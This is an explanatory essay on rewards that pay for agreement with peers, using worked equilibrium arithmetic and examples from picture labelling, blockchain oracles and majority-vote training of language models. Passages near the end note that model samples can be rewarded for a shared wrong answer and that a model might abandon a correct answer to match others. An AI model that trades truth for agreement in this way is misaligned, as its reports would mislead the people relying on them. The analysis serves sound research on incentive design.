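# Rewards for agreement as coordination games: when truth wins and when a shared falsehood does

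## What an agreement reward pays for

An agreement reward is a payment, or a training signal for an AI model, that depends on whether a report matches peers' reports, not on whether it is true. An online picture-labelling game used such a reward, several blockchain systems use one to settle disputes, and researchers have trained language models on one since 2025. In each case, somebody wants an honest answer but has no practical way to check it. Game theory is well suited to working out what the reward encourages, because one person's best answer depends on what the others will say. Her best answer is the truth if the others will tell the truth, but "yes" if they will all say "yes" whatever the facts.

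### Why not check the answer?

Often there is nothing to check a report against. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives several reasons. No objective outcome may exist, as with a product's "quality". The facts may exist but stay private, since only a product's owners know how often it breaks down. The outcome may depend on the report itself, as when a member of an admissions committee has an effective veto and can always make the outcome agree with her negative rating. Or the outcome may come too late to motivate anyone. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) adds the case of forecasting whether a firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm fails, nobody is left to pay the forecaster. She therefore cares about accuracy only if the firm survives, so she reports no risk of bankruptcy.

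Where the truth does become available, Lehmann advises basing payments directly on it, using bets or proper scoring rules (which pay forecasters the most, on average, for reporting the probability they really believe). Honest reporting is then the best strategy, whatever anyone else does.

The other obvious alternative is a flat fee, but it pays just as much to someone who makes no effort to form an accurate opinion. Waggoner and Chen (2014) note in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that on a multiple-choice questionnaire, ticking (a) every time may be easier. Comparing people's answers with those of their peers looks like a cheap way to reward effort and honesty.

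### Three systems that pay for agreement

The ESP game, a picture-labelling game, came first. Search engines and aids for blind users needed descriptions of millions of images, and paying people to write them was slow and very expensive. In the game, which von Ahn and Dabbish (2004) describe in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, two strangers see the same image, cannot communicate, and score points when both type the same word, which becomes a label for the image. In four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels. Players' only instruction was to "think like each other", not to describe the image, but the image was the one thing a pair had in common.

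Von Ahn and Dabbish recognized that a large group could use a website to agree to type "a" for every image, and that every pair from that group would then score every time. To prevent this, they paired players at random and planned to bring in recorded players if the time to agreement suddenly dropped. But players could also come to rely less on the image without conspiring. Weber, Robertson and Vojnović later tested a program that did not use the picture and guessed from the "taboo" words, which were earlier labels that players could no longer use. On data from Google's version of the game, it matched the human player 81% of the time on images with at least one taboo word (discussed in Jain and Parkes, 2013, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*).

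Voting systems on blockchains face a different obstacle, which is that software can verify a signature or a sum but cannot calculate the temperature in Berlin. Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, proposed asking many people and paying those whose answers fall in the middle half, in the hope that each would expect the others to give the true figure. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros*, explain the idea with the simpler question of whether it rained in Paris this morning. In their example, token holders vote in secret, and those in the majority gain 10% of their tokens while those in the minority lose 10%. Jurors in Kleros, their online court, similarly stake tokens, and those whose votes differ from the final ruling forfeit part of their stake to the jurors who voted for it. UMA, the protocol that settles contested bets on the prediction market Polymarket, also rewards votes that match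 the majority. A result reached this way can be "perfectly stable and perfectly wrong", according to Hochgürtel (2026) in *Guessing Is Not Judging*.

In the newest of these games, the players are samples from a single language model. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models on hard problems without labelled answers, because labelling at scale was becoming impractical. Their model answers the same question many times. They treat the most common answer as correct and give each attempt a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it does not. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that drawing more samples makes the majority answer more stable but cannot correct a majority that is wrong.

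### The game in plain words

The players are whoever gives the answers. Each player has a signal, which is what they privately observe or believe about the question, and makes a report, which is what they say. A strategy is a rule that fixes a report for every signal the player might receive. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) lists the four strategies without randomness that are possible when signals and reports can only be 0 or 1: reporting the signal, reporting its opposite, always saying 0, and always saying 1. Truth-telling means reporting the signal, so an honest player can still be mistaken about the world.

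Most of the theory also assumes a common prior. Before anyone receives a signal, all the players assign the same probabilities to the possible states of the world and to the signals each state would produce, and they know that they share these beliefs. After seeing her signal, a player updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Her expected pay then depends on how likely she thinks her peer is to say the same thing as she does.

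Paying for matches creates a coordination game, a game in which each player does best by choosing what the others choose. Drivers, for example, can all keep left or all keep right, but once everyone keeps left, nobody wants to keep right. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, players hold private signals, and whatever signal a player receives, no other report would earn her more on average, given the others' strategies. The equilibrium is strict if every other report would earn her strictly less. Neither definition requires reports to be true. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) describes the blockchain voting schemes as coordination games in which designers hope voters will settle on the truth.

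### Two players and a noisy signal

Suppose the state of the world is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two players each receive a signal that matches the state 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each player then reports 0 or 1, and each earns 1 if the reports match and 0 otherwise.

Take a player who sees 1 and expects her peer to be truthful. She believes the state is 1 with probability 0.75. Her peer sees 1 either because the state is 1 and his signal is right, or because the state is 0 and his signal is wrong:

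0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625

Reporting 1 therefore earns her 0.625 on average, and reporting 0 earns her 0.375. These payoffs are swapped when she sees 0, so truth-telling is an equilibrium in which each player earns 0.625 on average.

The table gives the first player's average payoff for three of the four strategies. The second player always gets the same payoff, since the two either match or don't.

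| First player's strategy | Second player reports his signal | Second player always says 1 | Second player always says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the signal | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always say 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always say 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In each column the largest number lies on the diagonal, so the best reply to each of these strategies is to copy it, and all three pairs on the diagonal are equilibria. But "always say 1" pays 1, while truth-telling pays 0.625. The buyer of the information then pays 60% more and learns nothing, because the reports no longer depend on the signals. Once both players have settled on "always say 1", neither has a reason to return to honesty alone, because her pay would fall from 1 to 0.5.

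Now change one thing and let state 1 be likely, with a prior of 80%. Imagine 100 questions of this kind. In 80 of them the state is 1, and the player wrongly sees 0 in a quarter of those, which makes 20. In the other 20 the state is 0, and she correctly sees 0 in three quarters of them, which makes 15. So she sees 0 on 35 occasions. On the first 20, her peer also sees 0 a quarter of the time, or 5 times. On the other 15 he sees 0 three quarters of the time, or 11.25 times. Altogether he agrees with her on 16.25 occasions out of 35:

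16.25 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.46

A player who sees 0 thus expects a truthful peer to say 0 only 46% of the time and 1 the other 54%, so she does better by reporting 1. When she sees 1, there is a 71% chance that her peer has seen 1 too, so she also reports 1. Against a truthful peer, always saying 1 earns 0.65 and honesty earns 0.625. The gap is small, but it means that truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium. Her peer can do the same arithmetic, and once both always say 1, each earns the full payment.

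Her report of 1 is also her own best guess, because the state is 1 on 20 of the 35 occasions when she sees 0. If the collector wanted only one person's best guess, little would be lost. The loss matters when the collector wants to combine many signals. With a hundred players and a true state of 0, about 75 of them see 0, and honest reports would reveal the state almost for certain. Under the agreement reward, all hundred report 1 instead. Those reports are right 80% of the time, the same as guessing 1 without asking anyone.

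That defence does not apply in an example from Miller and colleagues. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who has a bad experience should be about 79% sure that the product is bad. Yet she expects the next buyer to report a good experience with probability 54% and a bad one with probability 46%, so a reward for matching pays her to hide her own bad experience. These probabilities are the same as before because the two set-ups give every pair of signals the same probability (46.25% for two favourable signals, 16.25% for two unfavourable ones). Any payment based only on the reports must therefore treat the two cases alike, even though the player thinks her signal is probably misleading in the earlier case and probably right in this one.

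### Two separate problems

The first problem is that truthful reporting may not be an equilibrium. For the plain rule of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives the condition that whichever signal a player sees must also be the most likely one for her peer. In the running example, this holds as long as the prior on the likelier state is no higher than 75%, the accuracy of the signals. Above that, a player who sees the less likely answer, 0, still expects her peer to have seen 1. Because the signals are correlated, seeing 0 raises her estimate that her peer has also seen 0 from 35% to 46%, but that is less than half, so she is more likely to match by reporting 1. Kong and colleagues make the same point in general terms and conclude that encouraging agreement is "not sufficient" to make honest reports worthwhile.

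In such cases, players can dependably match only on common knowledge, meaning what they all know that they all know. In Waggoner and Chen's example, someone who recognises a woodcock in the ESP game may well type "bird" because her partner may not know the species. They prove that rewarding closeness of answers always has a strict equilibrium in which everyone answers from common knowledge alone, whatever the question and however the players' information is arranged. In the running example, no signal is common knowledge, since either player might have seen either one. Only the prior is left, and with an 80% prior the answer from common knowledge is always 1. They also prove that no scheme without verification can guarantee answers based on anything more detailed than common knowledge unless its designer assumes something about how the players' information fits together.

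The second problem is that even where truth-telling is an equilibrium, another equilibrium may pay more. The 50/50 version of the example has only this problem. As Frongillo and colleagues note, players who all give the same report always collect the maximum, whereas honest players with noisy signals must sometimes disagree and lose money. Better signals narrow the gap but don't reverse it. At 95% accuracy, truth-telling pays 0.905, while ignoring the signal and all giving the same report pays 1. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives these competing equilibria as one of two main reasons why people seldom use these mechanisms in practice, and Waggoner and Chen find that it is virtually impossible to design a mechanism without equilibria in which the reports carry no information.

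Fixing the first problem can leave the second in place. Miller and colleagues designed a payment that scores a report by how well it predicts a peer's report, instead of by whether the two match. Under this scheme, the buyer with the bad experience does best to admit it, provided she expects the next buyer to be honest. But Kong and colleagues show that the scheme also has other equilibria, some of them uninformative, and that truth-telling is typically not the one that pays best. Higher pay doesn't settle which equilibrium people choose, either, because strangers who cannot talk must each guess which one the other has in mind. That guess depends partly on which answer is salient, meaning that it stands out to both of them.

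## Focal points and the kinds of wrong equilibrium

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how people make this guess in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. His first example is a couple who lose each other in a department store without an agreed meeting place. The husband cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it too. Schelling called this kind of clue a focal point. Each person can use it to form an expectation of "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do".

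He tried several such puzzles on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When he asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people picked at random from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. Given a grid of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper left corner. Of those asked to write any positive number, two fifths wrote 1. When people had to meet a stranger in New York City, with no place or time given, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon.

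One of Schelling's puzzles already used a reward for agreement. Respondents saw the result of a first ballot, in which Robinson had 29 votes, Jones 28 and three other candidates fewer. They had no interest in who won, but would earn a reward for voting with the majority on the second ballot. In games like these, Schelling wrote, "any solution is 'correct' if enough people think so". Robinson got 20 votes out of 22, though a one-vote lead is little evidence that he was the better candidate. Schelling also tried a version with Jones and Robinson tied at 28, to show how hard ties are, but 16 people out of 18 chose Jones, apparently because his name came earlier on the list.

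What stands out depends on who is playing. Many who chose Grand Central were Yale students, and Schelling later told the Richmond Fed that the answer reflected the circumstances of male students in 1950s New England. A clue also works better if it is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

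### Two meanings of "focal"

Schelling's focal points are salient, but mechanism designers often use "focal" in a different sense. Kong and colleagues call an equilibrium focal if it gives every player a strictly larger expected payoff than any other equilibrium. We can check this from the payoffs, without asking what the players notice or expect of one another.

Sometimes an equilibrium is salient and also has the highest payoff. In the picture-labelling game, this would happen if players had agreed through a website to type "a" for every image.

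In another of Schelling's puzzles, everyone names an amount of money, and if all name the same amount, each can have that much. Any amount is an equilibrium, and a larger one always pays more, so players cannot coordinate by choosing the equilibrium that pays the most. Yet 12 of 41 people chose $1,000,000, and only three named an amount that was not a power of ten. Salience can even outweigh a player's own preference. When a match on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and a match on tails paid the reverse, 15 of the 22 people who stood to gain more from tails still chose heads.

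The difference matters in the 50/50 version of the two-player game. "Always say 1" and "always say 0" both pay 1, so neither is focal in Kong and colleagues' strict sense, and the payoffs don't help two strangers to choose between them. If each ignores the signal and picks one of the two constant answers at random, they match half the time and earn 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.625 that honesty pays. Now suppose that each picks 1 with probability *p*. They match with probability

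*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which is greater than 0.625 only if *p* is above 0.75 or below 0.25. Strangers therefore gain from ignoring the question only if one constant answer is salient enough to attract more than three quarters of them. Heads attracted 86% of Schelling's respondents, which would be enough.

Truth can also be salient. Waggoner and Chen note that people may naturally answer a question truthfully, and Kong and colleagues point out that a real surveyor has good reason to prime them to do so. This salience can help only where truth-telling is an equilibrium.

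### Four ways to agree on the wrong thing

Players who agree on something other than the truth may still give the buyer of their reports useful information, and he may or may not be able to tell that something is wrong.

| What everyone reports | Information about the question | Can a buyer who sees only the reports detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer every time | None | Usually, with enough players and questions |
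| Their signals, with the answers' names swapped | All of it, in code | Only if he knows that one signal is more common |
| A shared cue | Only as much as the cue happens to carry | Not in general |
| A sincere misconception | Misleading on that question, though faithful to what people believe | No |

It is hard to design a game that has no equilibrium in constant answers. Waggoner and Chen's proof starts by removing the signals from the game, so that players just choose reports. Any Nash equilibrium of this simpler game is also an equilibrium of the original, and its reports carry no information. But constant answers are fairly easy to notice. If ten players in the running example are honest, all ten give the same report only about 6% of the time, so a buyer who sees unanimity on question after question should be suspicious. A single unanimous answer is less suspicious if the question is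 easy, because honest people agree on easy questions too.

Players can also ignore their signals and toss coins to choose their reports. If everyone else does so, any report has a 50% chance of matching, and nobody gains by changing. Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, consider this equilibrium fragile, because if just two players start following a common cue, everyone else has a reason to follow it too.

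In a relabelling equilibrium, everyone who sees 1 says 0 and everyone who sees 0 says 1. Swapping both reports never turns a match into a mismatch, so this also pays 0.625 in the running example. A buyer who knew about the swap could reverse it and lose no information. But if the two states are equally likely, he cannot detect the swap, because honest and swapped reports follow the same pattern. An uneven prior can reveal it. If state 1 has a prior of 70%, players see 1 on 60% of questions, so over many questions honest reports are about 60% ones and swapped reports about 40%. This equilibrium probably matters more in proofs than in practice, since strangers rarely have reason to expect each other to swap the answers.

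Shared cues are harder to detect. Della Penna and Reid describe a professor who leaves all the exam grading to teaching assistants, who work at the same time and cannot see each other's marks. If an assistant expects a reward for agreement and believes the others favour neat handwriting or longer words, she has a reason to do the same, even if she knows the subject well enough to grade the answers on their merits.

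To see why the marks would not give her away, suppose that half the exams are good and, independently, half are neatly written. Each assistant judges quality correctly 75% of the time and neatness equally well, with independent errors. Whether they all grade for quality or all grade for neatness, half the marks are high and any two assistants agree on 62.5% of the exams. Della Penna and Reid's impossibility proof uses a pair of situations like this. A method that uses only the reports must produce the same result for both, so it is wrong about one. If neatness is easier to judge than quality, assistants who grade for neatness will agree more often than honest ones, and an algorithm that treats agreement as a sign of skill will rate them higher.

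People who share a sincere misconception all report honestly. Della Penna and Reid give the example of asking people to translate a foreign word that many of them assume means whatever it sounds like. An English speaker may well think that the Spanish *embarazada* means "embarrassed", though it means "pregnant". If she and her peers answer "embarrassed" because they believe it, they are reporting their signals, which is all that truth-telling requires. But their signals share an error, whereas in the running example errors are independent. Paying them to be more honest would change nothing, and their reports look just like those of a crowd that knows Spanish.

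Bilingual workers in the same crowd, by contrast, have an incentive to lie. Suppose that 70% of the workers sincerely believe in "embarrassed" and the other 30% are bilingual and know that the correct answer is "pregnant". Even if every other bilingual worker tells the truth, one who says "pregnant" matches a random peer only about 30% of the time, while "embarrassed" would match about 70% of the time. If she says "embarrassed" to earn more, she is lying and using the others' misconception as a shared cue, although the workers who hold that misconception give the same answer sincerely.

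### Common knowledge and what it leaves out

Agreement can also deprive the buyer of information when every report is true. In the common-knowledge equilibrium that Waggoner and Chen found in every such game, players who label pictures use only the features that both of them always recognise. If both can tell dogs from other animals, "dog" is common knowledge. If only one of them can recognise a dachshund, that player still reports just "dog". The label is correct, but the buyer pays both players and doesn't learn the breed that one of them knew.

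A wrong equilibrium can do much worse than lose detail. Waggoner and Chen construct an abstract case with three possible states of the world, which is easier to follow if the states are kinds of mushroom. In one wood, 40% of mushrooms are white and poisonous, 35% are white and edible, and 25% are yellow and edible. Ann has a test that shows whether a mushroom is poisonous, but cannot see its colour. Ben sees only the colour. Both know these proportions and what the other can observe. Each has to say "poisonous" or "edible" about the same mushroom, and each earns 1 if they agree.

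Suppose Ben starts out honest. He says "edible" for a yellow mushroom and "poisonous" for a white one, since 40 of every 75 white mushrooms are poisonous. Suppose Ann's test then shows a mushroom to be edible. Of every 60 edible mushrooms, 35 are white, and Ben will call those poisonous. Ann has a 58% chance of matching him if she says "poisonous" and a 42% chance if she tells the truth, so she says "poisonous". She also says it when the test does find poison, so she gives that answer every time. Ben's best reply is then to always say "poisonous" too, even when the mushroom is yellow.

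They now agree every time and are wrong about 60% of the mushrooms, although Ann always knew the right answer. When the mushroom is yellow, both know it is edible but call it poisonous. Ben can work out that Ann knows, but Ann cannot tell that Ben knows too.

The only common knowledge in this case is the proportions, which make "edible" the better guess. Always saying "edible" is therefore the equilibrium that Waggoner and Chen's theorem guarantees, and it would be right 60% of the time. The theorem does not guarantee that players who start from honest answers and reason about each other will reach it. Waggoner and Chen show that this reasoning can end arbitrarily badly, with both players always giving one answer when the other is almost always true. They prove that no agreement reward can rule out this kind of failure when the question asks for a most likely value or a median. Averages are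 safer, because if the players report numbers and their pay falls with the square of the distance between their reports, the same reasoning always ends at the average that common knowledge implies.

### Do language models find focal points?

Schelling's puzzles are easy to give to language models, which can answer without conferring. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came with one of three instructions: to pick an option, to guess what another player would choose, or to coordinate with another player. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

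The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choices score about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives average scores for people and for two families of open models from 2024, Meta's Llama (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen (72 billion).

| Questions | Players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
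|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam | Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham | Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham | Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people or better, but these scores compare models within one family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions.

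A small informal test of models from different companies also gave mixed results. Five reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each answered 75 short prompts. They were told to match the others and got a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches out of a possible 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, averaging 1.64. On average, two models matched about 43% of the time. They did well on concrete prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where the focal answer was "Paris", and all five answered "pond" for a minor lake. They did not all agree on "an island" or "a moon".

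These results don't show that the models are reasoning about one another, because models trained on much the same text may match simply by having the same favourite answers. The "pick" column tests this, since its instruction mentions no other player. People barely agree when they are only picking, and their scores rise by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham when they try to coordinate. Llama's scores rise by 11% and 13%, and Qwen's by 8% on both sets, so most of the models' agreement is already present when they are only picking.

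Other results from the study support this. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People who were trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when asked only to pick. Telling models to think like someone from Nottingham raised their scores, but it raised them more under "pick" than under "coordinate", so the gain doesn't seem to come from thinking about a partner. Longer reasoning didn't help either. When GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned at greater length, it often chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to coordinate when the order is random.

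*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested independent copies of the same model in games played once, without communication. The copies scored above the Nash equilibrium baseline in most types of two-player game, but open-weight models fell below it in games where the players had to choose differently. A tendency for copies to favour the same actions would produce this pattern, since it helps them match but hinders them when they need to differ. In team games with three possible actions, most models scored below the baseline.

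There is some evidence that models can adjust to what a game rewards, at least to some extent, even if shared favourites account for much of their agreement. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models played one game that rewarded matching and another that rewarded differing, and for most of them agreement rose in the first and fell in the second. A fixed bias could not produce both changes. In the matching game, when the other player was a copy of the same model, many more of the models' explanations described looking for an answer that both players would recognise as the way to coordinate.

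An agreement reward applies to both kinds of match. Samples that favour the same wrong answer receive the reward without any change in behaviour, like the workers who sincerely believe that *embarazada* means "embarrassed". A model that can adjust its answers to match others could also abandon a correct answer, as the bilingual worker does.

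## Which equilibrium a learning population reaches

Schelling's respondents had only the question and their idea of what a stranger would say. People who label pictures or grade essays for pay may do it hundreds of times, and they can see which earlier answers earned money. They can drop answers that pay badly and repeat those that pay well, without working out an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on the payments and on what most of them were doing at the start.

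### High pay and low risk

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) gave two ways to rank equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium, and somebody does better. Risk dominance is meant for a player who is unsure what the others will do. In a game with two strategies and the same payoffs for both players, the risk-dominant equilibrium uses the strategy that would earn a player more on average if her partner chose by tossing a coin.

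The payoff-dominant and risk-dominant equilibria can be different. Suppose two hunters must each choose, without talking, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Hunting the stag gives each hunter 4 if both do it, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare gives 3 whatever the other hunter does. If both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone. Hunting the stag together is payoff-dominant because it gives both hunters more. But if the other hunter is equally likely to choose either animal, hunting the stag yields 2 on average and hunting a hare yields 3, so hunting hares is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten thought rational players would choose the stag, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and favored risk dominance.

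The same game can be played by a large population of hunters who meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever strategy has had the higher payoff. Hunting stags has the higher payoff only if more than 75% of the others do it, so everyone ends up hunting stags if the population starts above that level and hares if it starts below. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Hunting hares is the risk-dominant equilibrium here and has the larger basin, as the risk-dominant equilibrium does in any game with two strategies and the same payoffs for both players. So a population may learn a different equilibrium even if the designer has made truth the one with the highest payoff.

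In the 50/50 version of the running example, if we leave out "always say 0" for now, always saying 1 is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant over honesty. It is payoff-dominant because two players who always say 1 earn 1 each, while two honest players earn 0.625 each. It is risk-dominant because, against a partner who is equally likely to be honest or to always say 1, it earns 0.75 and honesty earns 0.5625.

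### How a strategy spreads

Replicator dynamics, a model first used to study evolution, makes this kind of learning precise. At each moment, one works out what each strategy earns on average against the current mix of players, and then what the population as a whole earns on average. Strategies that earn more than the average gain followers, and strategies that earn less lose them:

rate of change of *x*ₖ = *x*ₖ × (*U*ₖ − *A*)

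Here *x*ₖ is the share of players who use strategy *k*, *U*ₖ is what that strategy earns against the current mix, and *A* is the population's average earnings. The rule can describe people who only notice that somebody else is doing better and sometimes copy them. Because it multiplies by a strategy's current share, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused, so a population that starts with no honest players will never have any.

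Suppose a share *x* of the population tells the truth and everyone else always says 1. An honest player matches another honest player with probability 0.625 and matches a player who always says 1 with probability 0.5. On average she earns

0.625*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.5 + 0.125*x*

A player who always says 1 matches an honest player half the time and matches his own kind every time, so he earns

0.5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 − 0.5*x*

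Honesty earns more only if 0.625*x* is greater than 0.5, which means that *x* must be above 80%.

| Share telling the truth | Honesty earns | Always saying 1 earns | Honest share then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6125 | 0.55 | rises towards 100% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | stays, until anything disturbs it |
| 70% | 0.5875 | 0.65 | falls towards 0% |
| 50% | 0.5625 | 0.75 | falls towards 0% |

A population in which 70% of people are honest therefore learns to be uninformative. The buyer can't predict this from his payments, because the average payment is lowest when 80% are honest and rises whether that share grows or shrinks.

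More accurate signals lower the share of honest players needed for honesty to earn more than always saying 1. If two honest players agree with probability *a*, that share must exceed 0.5/*a*. With signals that are right 95% of the time, *a* is 0.905 and the threshold drops to 55%. Perfect signals would lower it only to 50%. With the 80% prior there is no threshold, because always saying 1 earns more than honesty however many players are honest.

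With "always say 0" back in the game, honesty does better when the other players are split between the two constant answers. If 60% are honest and the other 40% split evenly, honesty earns 0.575 and each constant answer only 0.5, so honesty spreads. If all 40% say 1, that answer earns 0.7 and wins. But any lead that one constant answer has over the other tends to grow. Of all possible starting mixes of the three strategies, only about 10% end in honesty.

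### What mistakes add

So far, players have made no mistakes, so the starting point has determined which equilibrium the population reaches. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) asked what happens if players usually choose whatever currently pays best but occasionally pick a strategy at random. No equilibrium then lasts for ever, because eventually enough players will make mistakes at the same time to move the population into another basin.

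In a population of 100, an honest equilibrium breaks down if a little over 20 players switch to "always say 1" by mistake at the same time. To get back, a little over 80 would have to switch to honesty together. As mistakes become rarer, the second event becomes unlikely much faster than the first, so in the long run the population spends almost all its time giving constant answers. Game theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. In two-strategy games like this one, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

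However, the long run can take a very long time to arrive. In a large population, twenty of every hundred players may never make a mistake at the same time during a website's lifetime, so the starting point still matters a lot in practice. The result also depends on how people learn. If they imitate whoever is earning most instead of working out their own best reply, a payoff-dominant equilibrium can win even when it is risky. Imitation could therefore lead players to cooperate in a stag hunt, but it doesn't favor honesty here, because the constant answer both pays more and is less risky.

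### Measuring the truthful basin

The 10% basin comes from a made-up example, and real questions may differ. In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016) used 325,523 assessments from 17 online courses in which students graded one another's work. The assessments covered 104 questions with two to five possible grades. For each question, they estimated how common each level of quality was and how often students misjudged it. They then simulated a population of graders who could be honest, give everything the same grade, shade their grades up or down, or merge neighbouring grades. They started the simulation from 100 random mixes of these strategies and counted how many ended with everyone honest.

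The truthful basin was small both under the plain reward for matching and under the payment that Miller and colleagues designed to make truth an equilibrium. Making truth an equilibrium therefore did little on its own to lead populations to it. A third payment, from Jurca and Faltings (2009), pays nothing if a grader and three peers all give the same report, so constant answers are no longer equilibria. But in a two-grade test, Shnayder and colleagues found that populations could still settle very close to constant answers, with nearly everyone giving the same grade and a few giving the other.

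Payments that compare reports across several questions did much better. Correlated agreement, which rewards matches on the same question and deducts for matches between different questions, was the most reliable of those suited to this kind of course. Another method did about as well in theory, but only if a very large number of students graded each piece of work. With three graders per piece, which is more realistic for a course, it did noticeably worse.

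This ranking calls for a little caution, for two reasons. Shnayder and colleagues did not know what students really thought of the work, so they treated the grades students gave as honest. They also broke ties in favour of truth. Under correlated agreement, merging two grades can earn exactly the same reward as reporting them separately, and a tiny penalty on the dishonest strategy was enough to move the simulated population to truthful reporting. Real students might see no reason to make that change. Neither point does much to defend the plain matching reward, which had trouble even in simple invented cases where at least half the population started out honest.

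### A proof that some learners become honest

Simulations cover only the cases that are run, but *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) proves a convergence result for two players, Alice and Bob, who answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. Each earns 1 for matching the other's answer to the current question and loses 1 for matching the other's answer to the previous one. On each question, a player can report the signal they received, report its opposite, or answer 1 or 0 regardless of the signal.

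Suppose Alice always says 1. On each question she gains a point if Bob says 1 and loses a point if he said 1 on the previous question. Each 1 that Bob reports therefore adds a point on that question and subtracts a point on the next, so her total stays between −1 and 1 however many questions they answer. In the 50/50 running example, an honest player with an honest partner matches him 62.5% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions. She therefore gains 0.125 points per question on average, or about 10 points over 80 questions.

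Reporting the opposite of the signal always earns the negative of what honesty earns. At any time, then, at least one of these two informative strategies has earned a total of zero or more, so the constant answers can never eliminate both. If Alice leans towards honesty and Bob towards swapping the answers, both lose money until one of them changes strategy. Once they lean the same way, each makes that strategy more profitable for the other. Feng and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, they end up either both honest for good or both swapping for good. The second outcome is the relabelling equilibrium, which the payments cannot exclude.

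The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Every question produces its pair of signals independently and with the same probabilities, and all four combinations of signals can occur.
- Each way of agreeing (both 0 or both 1) is more likely than each way of disagreeing.
- The players choose on the basis of what each strategy would have earned in total so far. They treat the four strategies alike apart from these totals, and never prefer one with a lower total.
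- As one strategy's lead grows, the chance of choosing anything else falls to zero, and falls fast enough that its sum over all possible leads is finite.

They added the speed requirement in the last of these after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the version published in 2022. Without it, the players' probability of choosing the winning strategy still tends to 1, but they might keep choosing other strategies occasionally forever. A standard learning rule called multiplicative weights, which makes a strategy exponentially more likely as its total grows, satisfies the requirement.

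The assumption about signals can fail when the prior strongly favors one answer. With a 50/50 prior, each way of agreeing has probability 31.25% and each way of disagreeing 18.75%, so the running example satisfies the assumption. With an 80% prior, both players see 0 on only 16.25% of questions, which is less than 18.75%, so the theorem no longer applies. The cut-off is a prior of 75%, which is also where honesty stops being an equilibrium under the plain matching reward.

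The outcome also depends on how the players learn. A common standard in learning theory is "no regret", which means that in the long run a player could not have earned noticeably more per question by sticking to one fixed strategy. Feng and colleagues showed that this standard is too weak to guarantee truthful reports, because two players can agree in advance on a sequence of 0s and 1s that ignores their signals and still have no regret. They proved that no payment of this general type, based on a fixed number of recent reports, can lead every pair of no-regret learners to the truth.

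Their simulations add little support. As the revised paper acknowledges, the simulated signals did not meet the theorem's assumption, and the measure of success also counted pairs who had settled on the same constant answer.

### When a standard drifts

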